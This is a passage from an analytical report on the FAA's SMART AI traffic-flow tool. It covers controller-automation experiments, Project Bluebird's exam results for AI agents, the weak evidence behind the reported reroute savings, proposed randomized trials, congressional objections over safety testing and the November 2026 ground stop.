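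*Mismatches Between Automation and Human Strategies* (Westin, Borst and Hilburn, 2013) tested whether 16 professional controllers would accept advice more readily if it matched their own way of working. The controllers first resolved a series of conflicts by hand. In a later session they faced the same conflicts, with the map rotated and the names changed to prevent recognition, and a computer appeared to suggest solutions. Half of the suggestions repeated the controller's own earlier solution, and the other half were a colleague's different solution, which also worked.

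The controllers accepted 75 percent of their own solutions, which they thought a computer had produced, and 57 percent of their colleagues'. They also answered about a second faster when the solution was their own. Familiarity made a considerable difference even though all the advice would have kept the aircraft apart.

In a follow-up, *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*, the same three researchers tried to find out why controllers had rejected some replays in the first experiment. They repeated the method with 14 Swedish controllers, nine of them trainees. Each resolved the same conflict by hand four times. Ten of the 14 were fully consistent by at least one measure, such as which aircraft they turned, but few were consistent by all measures. Some of the rejected replays may therefore have been solutions that the controller no longer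 preferred.

The trainees accepted 14 of 18 suggestions that matched their style and 12 of 18 that didn't. A difference of two is too small to confirm the earlier result. The researchers also told the experienced group that some suggestions came from a controller and others from a computer. This group rated the suggestions labeled as human slightly safer, but accepted nearly all the suggestions from both sources.

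The largest of these experiments, *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution* (2022), used real machine learning and 34 controllers in Italy and Sweden. Some advice imitated the individual controller, some imitated the group, and some came from a program that looked for an efficient solution without copying anyone. Controllers preferred the efficient solutions to the ones that imitated them in one Italian scenario, but preferred the ones that imitated them in one of the Swedish scenarios.

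Much of the disagreement was about how far apart to keep the aircraft. In another Italian scenario, the researchers split the controllers into two halves by how close their usual distance was to the program's. When shown the fullest explanation, the typical controller in the closer half did not change the distance, while the typical one in the other half changed it by about 2.6 nautical miles.

The controllers did not accept more advice overall when it came with fuller explanations, and if anything they accepted less. Westin and colleagues suggested that the explanation showed controllers exactly what distance the program was aiming for, so those who wanted a different distance noticed. That is a good reason for the FAA not to make a high acceptance rate the goal of explaining SMART's recommendations, since an explanation is also useful when it leads a traffic manager to reject a bad plan.

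These results apply only partly to SMART. A controller in the experiments had a few seconds to judge one aircraft's turn. A traffic manager usually has longer, but the plan may affect hundreds of flights and several airlines, and the manager can't tell from a screen whether it will work. There may also be no earlier solution to compare it with, although experienced managers surely have preferred ways to handle a line of storms near New York.

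If SMART learned to imitate those habits, managers would probably accept more of its recommendations but would gain less from them, because they would have done much the same without the software. The most valuable recommendations are correct ones that the manager wouldn't have thought of, but these experiments suggest that people are more likely to refuse that kind.

### Accepting bad advice

The opposite danger is that people accept whatever the computer suggests. The five experienced controllers in the Swedish follow-up accepted 19 of 20 suggestions, and two participants agreed that they had accepted some suggestions despite disagreeing with them.

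The researchers had told everyone that the advice would always resolve the conflict, though perhaps not in the best way, so accepting it was safe and it would be unfair to call this over-reliance. For the same reason, the experiment can't show whether those controllers would have caught a dangerous suggestion, and SMART's reviewers have no guarantee that its suggestions will be safe.

An older experiment comes much closer to their job. In *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) gave 30 airline pilots, who had flown an average of 9,300 hours for airlines, a computer tool for rerouting flights around bad weather. Ten pilots could only sketch routes on a map, and the computer then calculated the time and fuel. Another ten could also ask the computer for a route that met certain limits on turbulence and rain. For the last ten,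 the computer suggested a route as soon as it found a problem with the original.

Each pilot worked through the same four flights. In the third, the researchers had the computer suggest a poor route that didn't allow for the storm moving differently than forecast. They tested whether pilots who saw this suggestion at the start would forget what they knew about forecasts.

That knowledge showed in the first flight, where one pilot used the sketching tool to draw a detour south of a storm. As he drew, he decided the storm might move farther south than forecast and adjusted the route to allow for this. He had to think about the weather because he was making the plan himself. Someone checking a finished route can compare its time and fuel with the original without considering what happens if the forecast is wrong.

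*Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning* describes how the team repeated the experiment with 27 airline dispatchers. *Brittleness in the design of cooperative problem-solving systems* covers both groups and concludes that a computer's suggestion can significantly affect a person's decision when it comes early in their own evaluation. The suggestion influenced both how people assessed the situation and how they judged the alternatives. A human check is therefore less independent than it seems, because the suggestion has already affected the person checking it.

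This result probably applies to SMART better than the experiments on separation do, because the participants were reviewing a route that depended on an uncertain weather forecast and had time to think. The software was primitive by today's standards, and forecasts have improved, but a traffic manager is still tempted to treat a predicted storm as certain. In the storm example from the previous section, that mistake wasted 90 aircraft-hours.

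The FAA could reduce the risk by asking managers, before they see SMART's recommendation, to write down the limits they would set. This would take time on a busy day, so it might be practical only for the first plan of the morning. The agency could also include deliberately bad recommendations in simulator training and count how many the managers catch.

Acceptance rates in live use can't show how well a team catches bad recommendations. Suppose SMART makes 1,000 recommendations and 50 of them are bad. One team accepts 95 percent of them roughly at random, so 47 or 48 bad ones get through. Another team rejects 40 of the bad ones and, by mistake, 10 good ones. It also accepts 95 percent, but only 10 bad ones get through.

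Air traffic controllers have habits that guard against over-reliance on software. For *Trust & Air Traffic Control*, Procter and Rouncefield (2026) watched controllers at work in two British operations rooms and interviewed them. The controllers use software that warns of possible conflicts. They learn from experience and from colleagues where it tends to go wrong, and they compare one tool with another when in doubt. They are trained never to rely on tools alone when making a decision.

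Traffic managers at the Command Center would find that last habit harder to keep if FMDS replaced most of their other tools. Two displays that use the same forecast will agree even when the forecast is wrong. An independent weather forecast, or a phone call to the relevant en route center, would be a better check.

Procter and Rouncefield also warn that people may lose skills if they only supervise software. British controllers must spend at least 14 hours a month controlling traffic to keep their qualification for a sector. A similar rule for FAA traffic managers might require them to build some plans without SMART, so that they stay in practice in case it fails.

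### AI agents that direct aircraft

In all these experiments, a person made the final decision about each suggestion. Project Bluebird, a British research program, instead tests AI agents that choose instructions themselves and give them to simulated aircraft. Its partners are the Alan Turing Institute, the University of Exeter and NATS, which provides air traffic control in the UK.

The agents practice in a simulation of British en route airspace. *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (2026) explains that the simulation combines NATS's historical and live data with a model of how aircraft move. The model produces a range of possible flight paths instead of one, because real aircraft don't all climb or turn alike.

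In *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026) gave two agents a version of the exam that NATS sets for new trainees after a five-month course. One agent, Hawk, follows rules that the team wrote with help from expert controllers. The other, Falcon, uses an optimization program to plan all the aircraft's paths together. Each agent controlled traffic in a fictional sector for three half-hour exercises that the team had kept out of its practice material. NATS instructors watched and wrote reports, and a separate assessor decided the final grades.

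| Area of the exam | Falcon, January 2025 | Hawk, January 2025 | Hawk, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory |
| Controlling | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |
| Planning | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |
| Coordination with nearby sectors | Satisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |

Both agents failed because a candidate has to be satisfactory in every area. Hawk improved a great deal in seven months, after the team changed its rules to detect conflicts earlier and position aircraft in advance.

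The assessors found that both agents had kept the aircraft apart, but the safety grades also reflect a stricter requirement. A controller must give instructions that would keep aircraft apart even if nobody said anything further. Suppose two aircraft are on crossing paths at the same height, and the controller expects to turn one of them in three minutes. If the radio fails before then, they may collide. Moving one to a different height first removes that risk. The assessor counted six occasions when Hawk failed to ensure separation in this way, and one unsafe instruction.

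The instructors' grades were reasonably consistent. At least seven instructors independently graded each of 19 exercises, some completed by human trainees and some by agents. Their agreement was 0.64 on a scale where 0 means no agreement and 1 means identical rankings. They were as consistent in grading the agents as in grading the trainees.

The exam was easier than the real job. The agents sent their instructions directly to the simulator, so they didn't have to speak to pilots or deal with misheard messages. The team also left out some negotiations with neighboring sectors. But neither agent resembles the large AI models of late 2026, so their failure doesn't show how well a newer system would do.

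The most recent results concern trust. In *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Procter, De Ath and colleagues (2026) asked controllers to think aloud while they watched Hawk and Falcon. The display marked the aircraft each agent was taking into account and, for Falcon, also drew the planned paths.

The controllers could often identify what had gone wrong. In one case, Hawk treated an aircraft as a threat to another ahead of it that was 12 knots slower, a difference one controller called "basically nothing." The faster aircraft would need 25 minutes to gain five nautical miles on the other, the distance controllers must keep between aircraft at the same height. Falcon's full plans gave the controllers more information, but the controllers found the plans harder to interpret.

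The controllers often judged both agents to be below the standard of good controlling, and trusted them less after repeated mistakes. One said that after an agent had twice failed to plan early for a pair of aircraft, "you become a lot more negative." Procter and colleagues call these findings preliminary, and the controllers were watching a simulation. But the findings suggest that an agent can be safe and easy to understand and still lose the trust of professionals because its work is clumsy.

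Bluebird's grades show how much more an AI would have to do if it took over from controllers. Hawk and Falcon have to allow enough room in every instruction they give for an unexpected turn or a misunderstanding, whereas SMART can leave those to people. The grades can't be used to judge SMART, because it has no part in separation.

The FAA could still borrow the method by having experienced traffic managers grade SMART's plans for past storms alongside plans by their colleagues, without knowing which were which. They would have to judge each plan on the information available at the time, since a poor plan can turn out well if the storm misses the airport. Bluebird's assessors also didn't judge by outcome alone, and they failed agents that had kept every aircraft apart.

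## Results from the FAA's live use of SMART

By 10 November 2026, 50 days after the FAA began using SMART, the software had contributed to 180 reroutes around Washington. The FAA said each flight saved an average of 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel. It released these first results on the day it extended SMART from three airports to the whole country. Ryan and Pope (2026, *FAA expands SMART air traffic tool*) both covered the announcement, but neither explains what the FAA compared the rerouted flights with, so the savings are hard to interpret.

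### From three airports to 22 centers

As of June, the FAA intended to begin with a demonstration in en route airspace at 24,000 feet and above, according to AVweb's *FAA SMART Airspace Tool Could Demo In September*. The agency would then expand as it validated the process, Broderick reported in *FAA Expands On New ATC Software Deployment Details*.

The FAA initially limited SMART to traffic for Reagan National, Dulles and Baltimore/Washington. The public had little warning of the launch date. Three days earlier, the agency had still said only that SMART would start in the fall of 2026, as Airways Magazine noted in *FAA Prepares to Field SMART in Washington in First Operational Deployment*.

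| Date | Days since launch | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 21 September 2026 | 0 | The FAA begins using SMART for three Washington-area airports |
| 9 October | 18 | Lawmakers ask for a pause |
| 10 November | 50 | The FAA reports 180 reroutes and extends SMART to all 22 en route centers |
| 19 November | 59 | Bedford describes SMART's use during a rocket launch |
| About 20 December | 90 | A 90-day evaluation would end, if it began at launch |

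The expansion was much faster than press reports had suggested. *FAA's Rollout of SMART AI System Left Out ATC Union* (Daleo, 2026) described a gradual spread across the country by 2027. *F.A.A. to Roll Out New A.I. Tool for Washington Airports* (Kavi and Demirjian, 2026) and *Feds Begin Leaving The Skies To AI In DC* (Chemello, 2026) both gave 2028 for nationwide use.

These dates may be consistent with what happened. The specialists who work with SMART are all in Washington, so the FAA could cover another center's airspace by sending advice to that center, probably without installing much. Full implementation presumably means that staff everywhere routinely use the software for every purpose the FAA intends, while the November announcement is evidence only of coverage.

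The FAA planned several uses for SMART. Airways Magazine cites a Reuters report that the software's first job would be rescheduling flights that bad weather had cancelled. It also quotes Bedford's testimony to a House subcommittee on 15 September that the software would adjust "departure times, routes, and timing at designated points enroute." The November results cover only routes, so they don't show whether SMART prevented a cancellation or whether any airline moved a departure on its advice.

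### How a recommendation reaches a flight

Suppose a flight from Atlanta is due at Reagan National at 5 p.m., and a line of storms is moving toward its usual route. SMART uses about 200 data streams, including weather, flight paths, traffic volumes and controller staffing, and predicts that too many flights will try to pass west of the storms between 4 and 5 p.m.

FAA specialists at the SMART center in Washington review this forecast and send a recommendation to the Command Center in Warrenton, perhaps to route the Atlanta flight and a few others farther east. The Command Center passes it to the facilities responsible for the airspace, where local managers decide whether to act on it. If they do and the aircraft is still at the gate, its dispatcher and captain must also agree to the new route. Controllers keep the aircraft separated from other traffic throughout.

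The local manager is a valuable check because someone at the en route center may know that a controller has just gone home sick or that a radio frequency is unreliable. But two other offices have already backed the advice by the time it arrives. Layton, Smith and McCoy's experiment with pilots showed that an early suggestion can strongly affect a person's judgment, and an endorsement from headquarters probably adds to the effect. A manager who sees only the recommendation also can't tell how close the specialists came to rejecting it.

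Passing advice through three offices also takes time. If each office needs ten minutes, half an hour goes by before anyone calls the airline. That delay matters little when a storm is four hours away, but if one builds in 45 minutes, the aircraft may have taken off before the call.

It is also unclear whether the software or the specialists work out the reroutes. The FAA's launch announcement describes a platform that uses the data "to produce recommendations." But agency officials told General Aviation News that specialists use it to see future conditions and "make recommendations to fix the problems before they arise" (*FAA Launches New AI Air Traffic Control Tool*, 2026). If the specialists work out the new routes, the 180 reroutes result from both the software and a team of planners who concentrate on Washington traffic, some of whom might have found the same routes with the old tools.

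### What 180 flights amount to

The reported savings total 30 hours and about 14,400 gallons, averaging 36 minutes and 288 gallons a day across 3.6 flights over 50 days. The earlier estimate for Alaska's trial of Flyways, which covered a small part of one airline's schedule, was 38 changed flights a day.

The three Washington-area airports together handle very roughly 2,000 takeoffs and landings a day, or 100,000 over the 50 days. On that assumption, SMART helped to reroute about one flight in 550, and the time saved was about one second per flight when averaged over all flights.

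The time saved was also small compared with total delay. If one flight in five ran late, by 40 minutes on average, the airports had 800,000 minutes of delay in the period. The 1,800 minutes saved would be about 0.2 percent of that. Even if the true total were half or twice as large, passengers at these airports as a whole would not have noticed SMART.

A limited first use would have small effects, so it matters more whether the savings could grow enough to justify the cost. At a hypothetical $2.50 a gallon, saving 80 gallons of fuel is worth $200. If each flight carries 100 passengers and an hour of a passenger's time is worth $50, saving 10 minutes is worth another $833. Each reroute would then be worth a little over $1,000, leaving out crew and maintenance costs.

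The FAA contract averages about $73 million a year at its ceiling. To cover that from reroutes alone, SMART would have to produce around 190 a day nationwide. At the Washington rate of one flight in 550, the country's 50,000 daily flights would yield about 90. That is about half the number needed, but the contract also pays for replacing the Command Center's old computer system. This comparison assumes that the reported savings are real and that Washington is typical.

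The people who review the advice would also have much more to do. Ninety accepted reroutes in a 14-hour day is one every nine minutes, and the specialists would have to examine the rejected ones too. The Washington results come from fewer than four reroutes a day, when careful review is easy, so they can't show how well the same chain of offices would handle many times more.

A Boeing 737 burns 13 gallons of fuel a minute, so ten fewer minutes in the air should save about 130 gallons. The FAA reported a saving of nearly 80. Smaller regional jets, which are common at Reagan National, burn less and could explain the difference. Or the flights may have saved about six minutes in the air and four at the gate, where an aircraft uses hardly any fuel.

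Either way, much of the saving must have come during flight, since avoiding a ground delay saves time but little fuel. The rerouted flights probably flew shorter paths, had better winds or avoided holding patterns. Flyways already offers airlines shorter paths and better winds, so the FAA may so far have gained mostly benefits that airlines could buy for themselves.

### The missing baseline

Every saving is the difference between an actual result and an estimate, or between two estimates, because a flight cannot take both its old route and its new one.

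Suppose the airline's plan allowed 95 minutes for the flight from Atlanta. SMART predicted that congestion would add 15 minutes, for a total of 110, and that the eastern route would take 100. The flight went east and took 102 minutes. The storms then weakened, so the original route would have taken 100.

| Comparison | Old route | New route | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMART's forecast for both routes | 110 minutes | 100 minutes | 10 minutes |
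| Forecast for the old route, actual time on the new one | 110 | 102 | 8 |
| Airline's plan, actual time on the new route | 95 | 102 | −7 |
| What would have happened, actual time on the new route | 100 | 102 | −2 |

The same flight can count as saving ten minutes or losing two, depending on which row is used. The last row is the one that matters to passengers, but nobody can observe its 100 minutes directly. The FAA could estimate that figure from similar flights that stayed on the old route that afternoon. If it used the first row, the savings would include SMART's own errors, and an exaggerated storm forecast would make the software look better.

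The time saved may also have varied widely between flights. If ten of the 180 flights each avoided a two-hour delay, they account for 1,200 of the 1,800 minutes, and the other 170 saved about three and a half minutes each. In that case SMART would be most valuable on a few days with long delays, and the FAA should judge it mainly by those. If nearly every flight saved about ten minutes, SMART would be more like a route-finding tool for ordinary days. Publishing the time saved on each of the 180 flights, with its date, would show which is the case.

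### Other flights and refused advice

An average over rerouted flights leaves out everyone else, and that could either understate or overstate SMART's benefit.

In the earlier storm example, each 20-minute detour saved the whole group four hours of waiting. The FAA's method would count each of those reroutes as a 20-minute loss, even though a traffic manager ought to make them. A good tool for traffic flow management may well make the flights it reroutes slightly worse off. If the 180 Washington reroutes had also relieved congestion on the scale of the storm example, they would have saved other flights about 720 hours, compared with the 30 hours the FAA reported.

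The opposite is also possible, because a flight that joins a busy route can delay the flights behind it by more time than it saves. To find out which happened, the FAA would have to add up the delay for every flight that used the same airspace.

The results also leave out refused recommendations. If local managers received 200 suggestions and used 180, they evidently found SMART's advice very good. If they received 1,000, the average saving was 1.8 minutes per suggestion. If three people spent five minutes each on every suggestion, 1,000 of them would take 250 hours of staff time. That might still be worthwhile, since 30 hours saved on flights with 100 passengers is 3,000 passenger-hours, but it would take a lot of busy managers' attention.

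The refusals would be especially useful for checking SMART's forecasts, because accepted advice can prevent the congestion that SMART predicted. After a refusal, the traffic goes ahead as planned and the FAA can count the aircraft that turn up. Managers presumably refuse the advice they find least convincing, so the forecasts behind it would be less accurate than average. Even so, if half of those forecasts proved right, the FAA would learn that its managers were turning down good advice.

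### Why the FAA expanded after 50 days

Ryan reports that the FAA had planned a 90-day evaluation and that lawmakers asked what standard SMART would have to meet before nationwide use. If the evaluation began at launch, the FAA expanded its use of SMART with about 40 days left. It may be continuing the evaluation on a larger scale.

The FAA expects nationwide use of SMART to reduce delays and fuel consumption. Duffy promised at the launch that it would "slash those frustrating delays," relieve controllers and lower fares. The Jerusalem Post's *FAA asked to pause use of Washington-area flight management AI tool* quotes Bedford as saying, "We'll make much better decisions if we have better decision-making tools." The FAA could have given all of these reasons on 20 December, before it had any results from live use.

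A better argument for expanding early is that traffic flow is a national problem. The flight from Atlanta spends much of its time in airspace that other centers manage, and a storm over Ohio can delay departures in Washington. According to the FAA's fact sheet, avoidable delays occur partly because the agency and airlines plan from different data on different timelines. A shared forecast is more useful when all the centers work from it. The FAA could also argue that the risk is low, because local managers can refuse any recommendation.

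But 50 days in autumn are a limited test. The period missed the summer thunderstorm season, Thanksgiving and most winter weather, and it included only 180 reroutes. When something hasn't happened in n attempts, statisticians often use 3/n as the highest plausible rate. So even if none of the reroutes overloaded another sector, the true rate of overloads could be as high as one in 60. At the same pace, the full 90 days would have added about 144 reroutes and lowered that limit to about one in 108.

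That gain is modest, so the extra flights alone were a weak reason to wait. But the FAA gave up its comparison group on 10 November, when every center got SMART. Until then, it could have compared Washington with similar airspace that didn't use the software. Now, if delays fall this winter, the cause could be mild weather or better staffing rather than SMART.

Bedford has since described another use of SMART, for which he claimed no savings. He told an aerospace conference on 19 November that a "space data integrator" within SMART had helped the FAA monitor the 15th test flight of SpaceX's Starship rocket (Daleo, 2026, *Bedford*). The FAA closes airspace where launch debris might fall, and many flights could benefit if better tracking lets it reopen that airspace ten minutes sooner.

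It is hard to tell how much of this is new, because the FAA had already announced a tool called the Space Data Integrator in 2021, five years before it chose ASI. The FAA could show what SMART has added by publishing how long airspace stayed closed after the danger had passed, for this launch and earlier ones. As of early December, the 180 reroutes were still the main public evidence on whether SMART saves time.

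### How to measure the effect

Kavi and Demirjian described the phased rollout as a chance to learn whether AI can help staff work around disruptions "more efficiently than they can on their own." Answering that requires comparing how the same staff perform with and without SMART in similar weather.

The FAA could have made the comparison while expanding. For example, it could have put the en route centers in random order and started two every two weeks, which would have taken 20 weeks from the first pair to the last. In any two-week period, analysts could compare centers that had SMART with centers that did not have it yet. A national holiday or a change in airline schedules would affect both groups. Storms would affect some centers more than others, but the random order would keep the FAA from starting with the centers most likely to do well.

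The weakness of this design is that flights cross several centers. If SMART prevents a backlog over Cleveland, New York benefits too, so comparing the two makes SMART's effect look smaller than it is. Introducing SMART at neighboring centers at the same time would reduce the problem but leave fewer groups to compare.

The FAA can still avoid much of that difficulty by alternating days with and without SMART. Each morning, staff would classify the forecast as calm or stormy, and a computer would choose at random whether to use SMART across the whole country that day. Randomizing calm and stormy days separately would keep the number of stormy days with and without SMART roughly equal. Some delays carry over when aircraft end the night in the wrong city, so analysts might ignore the first few hours of each day.

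On the days without SMART, the software would keep running, and the FAA would record its recommendations without showing them to anyone who manages traffic. The same specialists would work with the older tools, which would separate the value of the software from the value of having more planners. Analysts could also use the recorded recommendations to compare the flights SMART would have changed with those it recommended changing on the other days.

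That comparison should include refused recommendations, because otherwise the managers' choices would distort it. Suppose managers accept half of the recommendations and each accepted reroute saves ten minutes, so the average saving over all recommendations is five minutes. If delays typically vary by 20 minutes from flight to flight, about 256 flights in each group would give an 80 percent chance of detecting that saving. At the Washington pace of 3.6 accepted reroutes a day, SMART would make 7.2 recommendations a day and the test would take 71 days.

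So a 90-day evaluation could have been just long enough. But flights on the same day share the same weather, so they provide less information than assumed in the calculation, and the real test might need twice as many flights. With all 22 centers taking part, it should be much easier to get enough.

Measuring the effect on other flights is harder. Suppose total delay at the three Washington airports varies by 5,000 minutes from day to day. Detecting a saving of 36 minutes a day in that total would take more than 800 years of data with SMART and as many without. If each reroute saved other flights four hours, as in the storm example, the same test would take about a year and a half of each. Accounting for the weather forecast would remove much of the ordinary variation and could cut that to a few months.

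The FAA would therefore learn most by concentrating on bad days and on the airspace where SMART predicts congestion. It should measure delays, airborne holding, diversions and cancellations there, and ask controllers about their workload. It would also have to exclude disruptions unrelated to the forecasts, such as the November ground stop. An outside body, such as GAO, could set these rules before seeing any results.

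On days without SMART, the staff watching its hidden recommendations would have to make one exception and alert the Command Center if the software warned of a dangerous overload. Analysts should still count such a day as one without SMART, because dropping it would remove the kind of day on which the software might matter most.

The main drawback of such a trial is losing SMART's benefit on the days without it. At the Washington pace, 45 such days would mean about 162 fewer reroutes and 27 lost hours, a small loss in exchange for evidence about a system that could cost $875 million. If SMART's benefit is much larger than that, the difference should show up quickly and the FAA could end the trial early.

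## The dispute over safety testing and the November 2026 ground stop

The FAA published the savings from its first 180 reroutes but did not say how it had tested SMART before using it with real flights. On 9 October 2026, 18 days after the launch, more than two dozen members of Congress asked about the testing and wanted the agency to pause SMART until it answered. A month later, the FAA extended the software to the whole country. Three days after that, a telecommunications failure stopped departures nationwide, and reporters asked whether SMART was to blame.

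### What lawmakers asked for

April McClain Delaney of Maryland and five other House members led the October letter, according to Representative Ocasio-Cortez's *Ocasio-Cortez, McClain Delaney, Beyer, Mfume, Subramanyam, and Elfreth Lead Calls to Pause* (2026). Five of the six represent districts in Maryland or Virginia. In the letter, which Ocasio-Cortez (2026) published, they objected to trying out the software around Washington, where a passenger flight and a military helicopter collided in January 2025, killing 67 people. They said they had seen no safety evaluation or test report and knew of no effort to train the staff.

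The collision explains why the region's representatives wanted evidence, but it is a weak argument against SMART itself. Preventing such a collision depends on keeping nearby aircraft apart, whereas SMART plans traffic hours ahead. The lack of test reports is the stronger objection, and it would apply anywhere in the country.

The lawmakers asked whether the FAA had made an In-Service Decision, its formal approval for a new system to begin operating, and which official had made it. They also asked for the signed record of a Safety Risk Management evaluation, in which FAA staff list what could go wrong, rate the likelihood and severity of each hazard, and decide how to reduce the worst risks. If the FAA evaluated SMART this way, the record should already cover bad forecasts, outages and faulty data. Sending Congress a copy would be the quickest way to answer the critics.

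The dispute also involved a White House budget office memorandum on how federal agencies use AI, which classes AI in "traffic control systems and other systems controlling physical transit" as high-impact. Agencies must test high-impact AI before using it, obtain an independently reviewed assessment of its effects and train its operators. The FAA could argue that SMART isn't high-impact because it plans traffic rather than controlling it, but the lawmakers pointed out that the memorandum would then require a written determination. The department should therefore have a document to show Congress either way.

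A week earlier, Don Beyer of Virginia, one of the letter's leaders, had "a good conversation" with FAA head Bryan Bedford that eased some of his worries, according to Graham (2026) in *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool*. Beyer still signed the letter.

On 13 October, 23 Democrats on the House transportation committee asked the GAO to review SMART and the FAA's plan for introducing it to frontline staff. They worried that SMART might interfere with experienced controllers' decisions or "hallucinate safety-critical information" (Johnsson, 2026, *Democratic lawmakers take aim at FAA's new AI-driven air traffic tool*).

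"Hallucination" usually refers to a false but plausible statement from a language model, such as a chatbot. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy has called SMART essentially "dumb AI," according to The Jerusalem Post's *US lawmakers raise alarm at national use of FAA AI aviation tool*. If SMART is just a forecasting tool, as the FAA's description suggests, an ordinary forecasting error is a much more likely danger than a hallucination. But ASI hasn't published its methods, so outsiders can't tell whether a language model writes any of the recommendations. The October letter included a better question, about which AI models SMART uses and how the FAA checked their accuracy.

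Rick Larsen, the committee's senior Democrat, led another letter on 24 November. Its 24 signers criticized the "sudden expansion of a largely untested system," The Jerusalem Post reported.

| Date | Who signed | What they wanted | The FAA's known public response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 October | More than two dozen lawmakers | A pause, and answers by 19 October | Nationwide expansion on 10 November, with no answers on testing or training |
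| 13 October | 23 House Democrats | A GAO review | None needed, since the request went to GAO |
| 24 November | 24 House Democrats | Validation data and outage safeguards, by 30 November | No comment, but a promise to reply to the lawmakers directly |

Ryan and Pope both noted that the FAA did not answer the October questions about testing and training when it announced the expansion. Two weeks later, according to Ryan's *Lawmakers Question FAA’s Nationwide AI Rollout* (2026), the 24 Democrats wrote that they had "yet to receive any substantive information" proving that the agency had properly validated SMART. The FAA has promised to reply directly, which may satisfy Congress, but the public would see the reply only if the agency or the lawmakers released it.

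The FAA may have tested SMART and withheld the reports because they contain security details or ASI's trade secrets. But nobody outside the agency can count unseen reports as evidence that SMART is safe. The FAA could publish a summary of what it tested and how often the software was wrong without revealing much sensitive information.

The signers of the last two letters are all Democrats with a political reason to criticize a program that Duffy has promoted heavily. Johnsson expected the program to face more scrutiny if Democrats won the House in November. The signers' motives have little bearing on the testing questions, though, since a safety record would be just as informative if Republicans had asked for it.

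ASI's best answer to the claim that its software is "largely untested" is its work with airlines. In the FAA's June announcement of the contract, ASI's chief executive, Phillip Buckendorf, called the software "commercially proven technology" that major airlines already used. He also explained how it works in an October interview with NPR. *Do AI and air traffic control mix?* (Rose, 2026) places that interview in the context of rising public anxiety about AI.

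Buckendorf and the lawmakers could both be right. Dispatchers had tested ASI's route forecasts for years, but when the FAA expanded SMART, its own staff had used it for only 50 days in one region. Airline experience couldn't show how well three layers of FAA offices would catch a bad recommendation, or what would happen if several airlines had to move flights at once.

### The union, the airlines and FAA staff

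The National Air Traffic Controllers Association, the controllers' union, has said it had no part in SMART's design, testing or implementation. The October letter's signers also wrote that several sources had told them frontline workers heard about the launch only days beforehand or not at all. They didn't name the sources, but the account fits the union's statement and the short notice the public got.

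A union wants to protect its members' jobs and its own influence, so it isn't a neutral judge of the software. But its claim about being left out is easy to check. If controllers did help test SMART on the union's behalf, the FAA could say who and when.

Duffy's main reply is that controllers remain in charge and SMART only makes recommendations. This is a good answer to the concern that the software gives orders to aircraft. It also weakens the case for training every controller, because most of them would never use SMART. But the specialists in Washington, the Command Center's staff and the local managers still need training, because they have to decide whether a recommendation is sound.

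A harder question for the FAA in the October letter was whether controllers can override a SMART recommendation after their local managers have accepted it. A controller can always turn an aircraft to keep it away from another one, but can't undo a plan that sent ten extra flights to the sector once they have arrived.

The idea that SMART isn't a safety system predates the dispute. In May 2026, while three companies were still competing for the work, one participant said the project wasn't focused on "safety critical functions," according to *How the FAA wants to use artificial intelligence* (Ogozalek and Pawlyk, 2026). That is true of its purpose, but software meant only to reduce delays can still affect safety by giving controllers too much to do.

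Airlines for America, the trade association of the large US airlines, supported the project when the FAA awarded the contract. Its chief executive, Chris Sununu, called SMART "an encouraging step forward" and said airlines were working closely with the FAA to ensure it provided more efficient routes. He was expressing support for the plan three months before the launch, so he was not responding to the later complaints. The October letter's signers cited a September Politico article, "Inside airlines' panic as FAA pushed new AI tool," in which industry officials doubted that the software was "ready to immediately transform flight operations." Airlines may well want the benefits expected from SMART and still think the FAA introduced it too quickly.

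The most serious allegation has the least public evidence. In their November letter, the 24 Democrats cited reports that the FAA may have retaliated against employees who questioned how fast it was deploying SMART. Ryan and The Jerusalem Post both relayed this secondhand and gave no names or details of what happened to the employees. The FAA declined to comment on the letter. The allegation remains unproven, and an inspector general or a congressional investigator would have to interview the employees to settle it.

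If it is true, it would also make the evidence about SMART less reliable, because the FAA relies on its staff to notice and report bad recommendations. Suppose traffic managers spot 20 dangerous recommendations in a month and would normally report 15 of them. If they report only three out of fear, the software will look five times safer in the FAA's records even though it hasn't improved.

### The ground stop of 13 November

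At about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, 13 November, the FAA had a technical problem that led it to stop departures across the country "out of an abundance of caution," according to its question-and-answer page, *Nationwide Ground Stop*. *FAA Rules Out SMART AI System as Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop* (Ryan, 2026) reported that the order began at around 3:54 p.m. and that the agency lifted it at 8:15 p.m., about four hours and 21 minutes later. News reports of a stop of nearly five hours make sense if they count from the first sign of trouble.

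In its first statement, the FAA mentioned communication problems at "multiple" en route centers. Duffy said the problem affected all of them, according to *FAA issues nationwide ground stop for all U.S. airports* (Rose, Kim and Chappell, 2026). That evening, he explained that radar data and communication with aircraft had become inconsistent. The FAA never lost either completely.

More than 3,500 aircraft were in the air when the stop began, and at least 827 flights had diverted by 7:05 p.m. A ground stop doesn't by itself send airborne flights to other airports. Controllers with unreliable data may have needed to handle fewer aircraft at once. Airports may also have run short of gates because aircraft that couldn't leave still occupied them.

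The FAA let medical flights, critical cargo and law enforcement flights depart during the stop. Afterward, it gave charter flights with 60 to 100 passengers priority over smaller aircraft. The disruption continued after departures resumed because many aircraft and crews were in the wrong cities. The November letter's signers estimated that airlines had canceled flights for 1.5 million passengers. At 100 passengers a flight, that would be 15,000 flights.

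Officials blamed overloaded switches and routers in the FAA's aging telecommunications network. Duffy said newly installed digital equipment had kept working while older analog systems had problems. Routers handle digital data, so "analog" is at best a loose description of everything that failed. Markwayne Mullin, the homeland security secretary, said there was no sign so far that hackers or AI had interfered, but investigators hadn't yet established the underlying cause.

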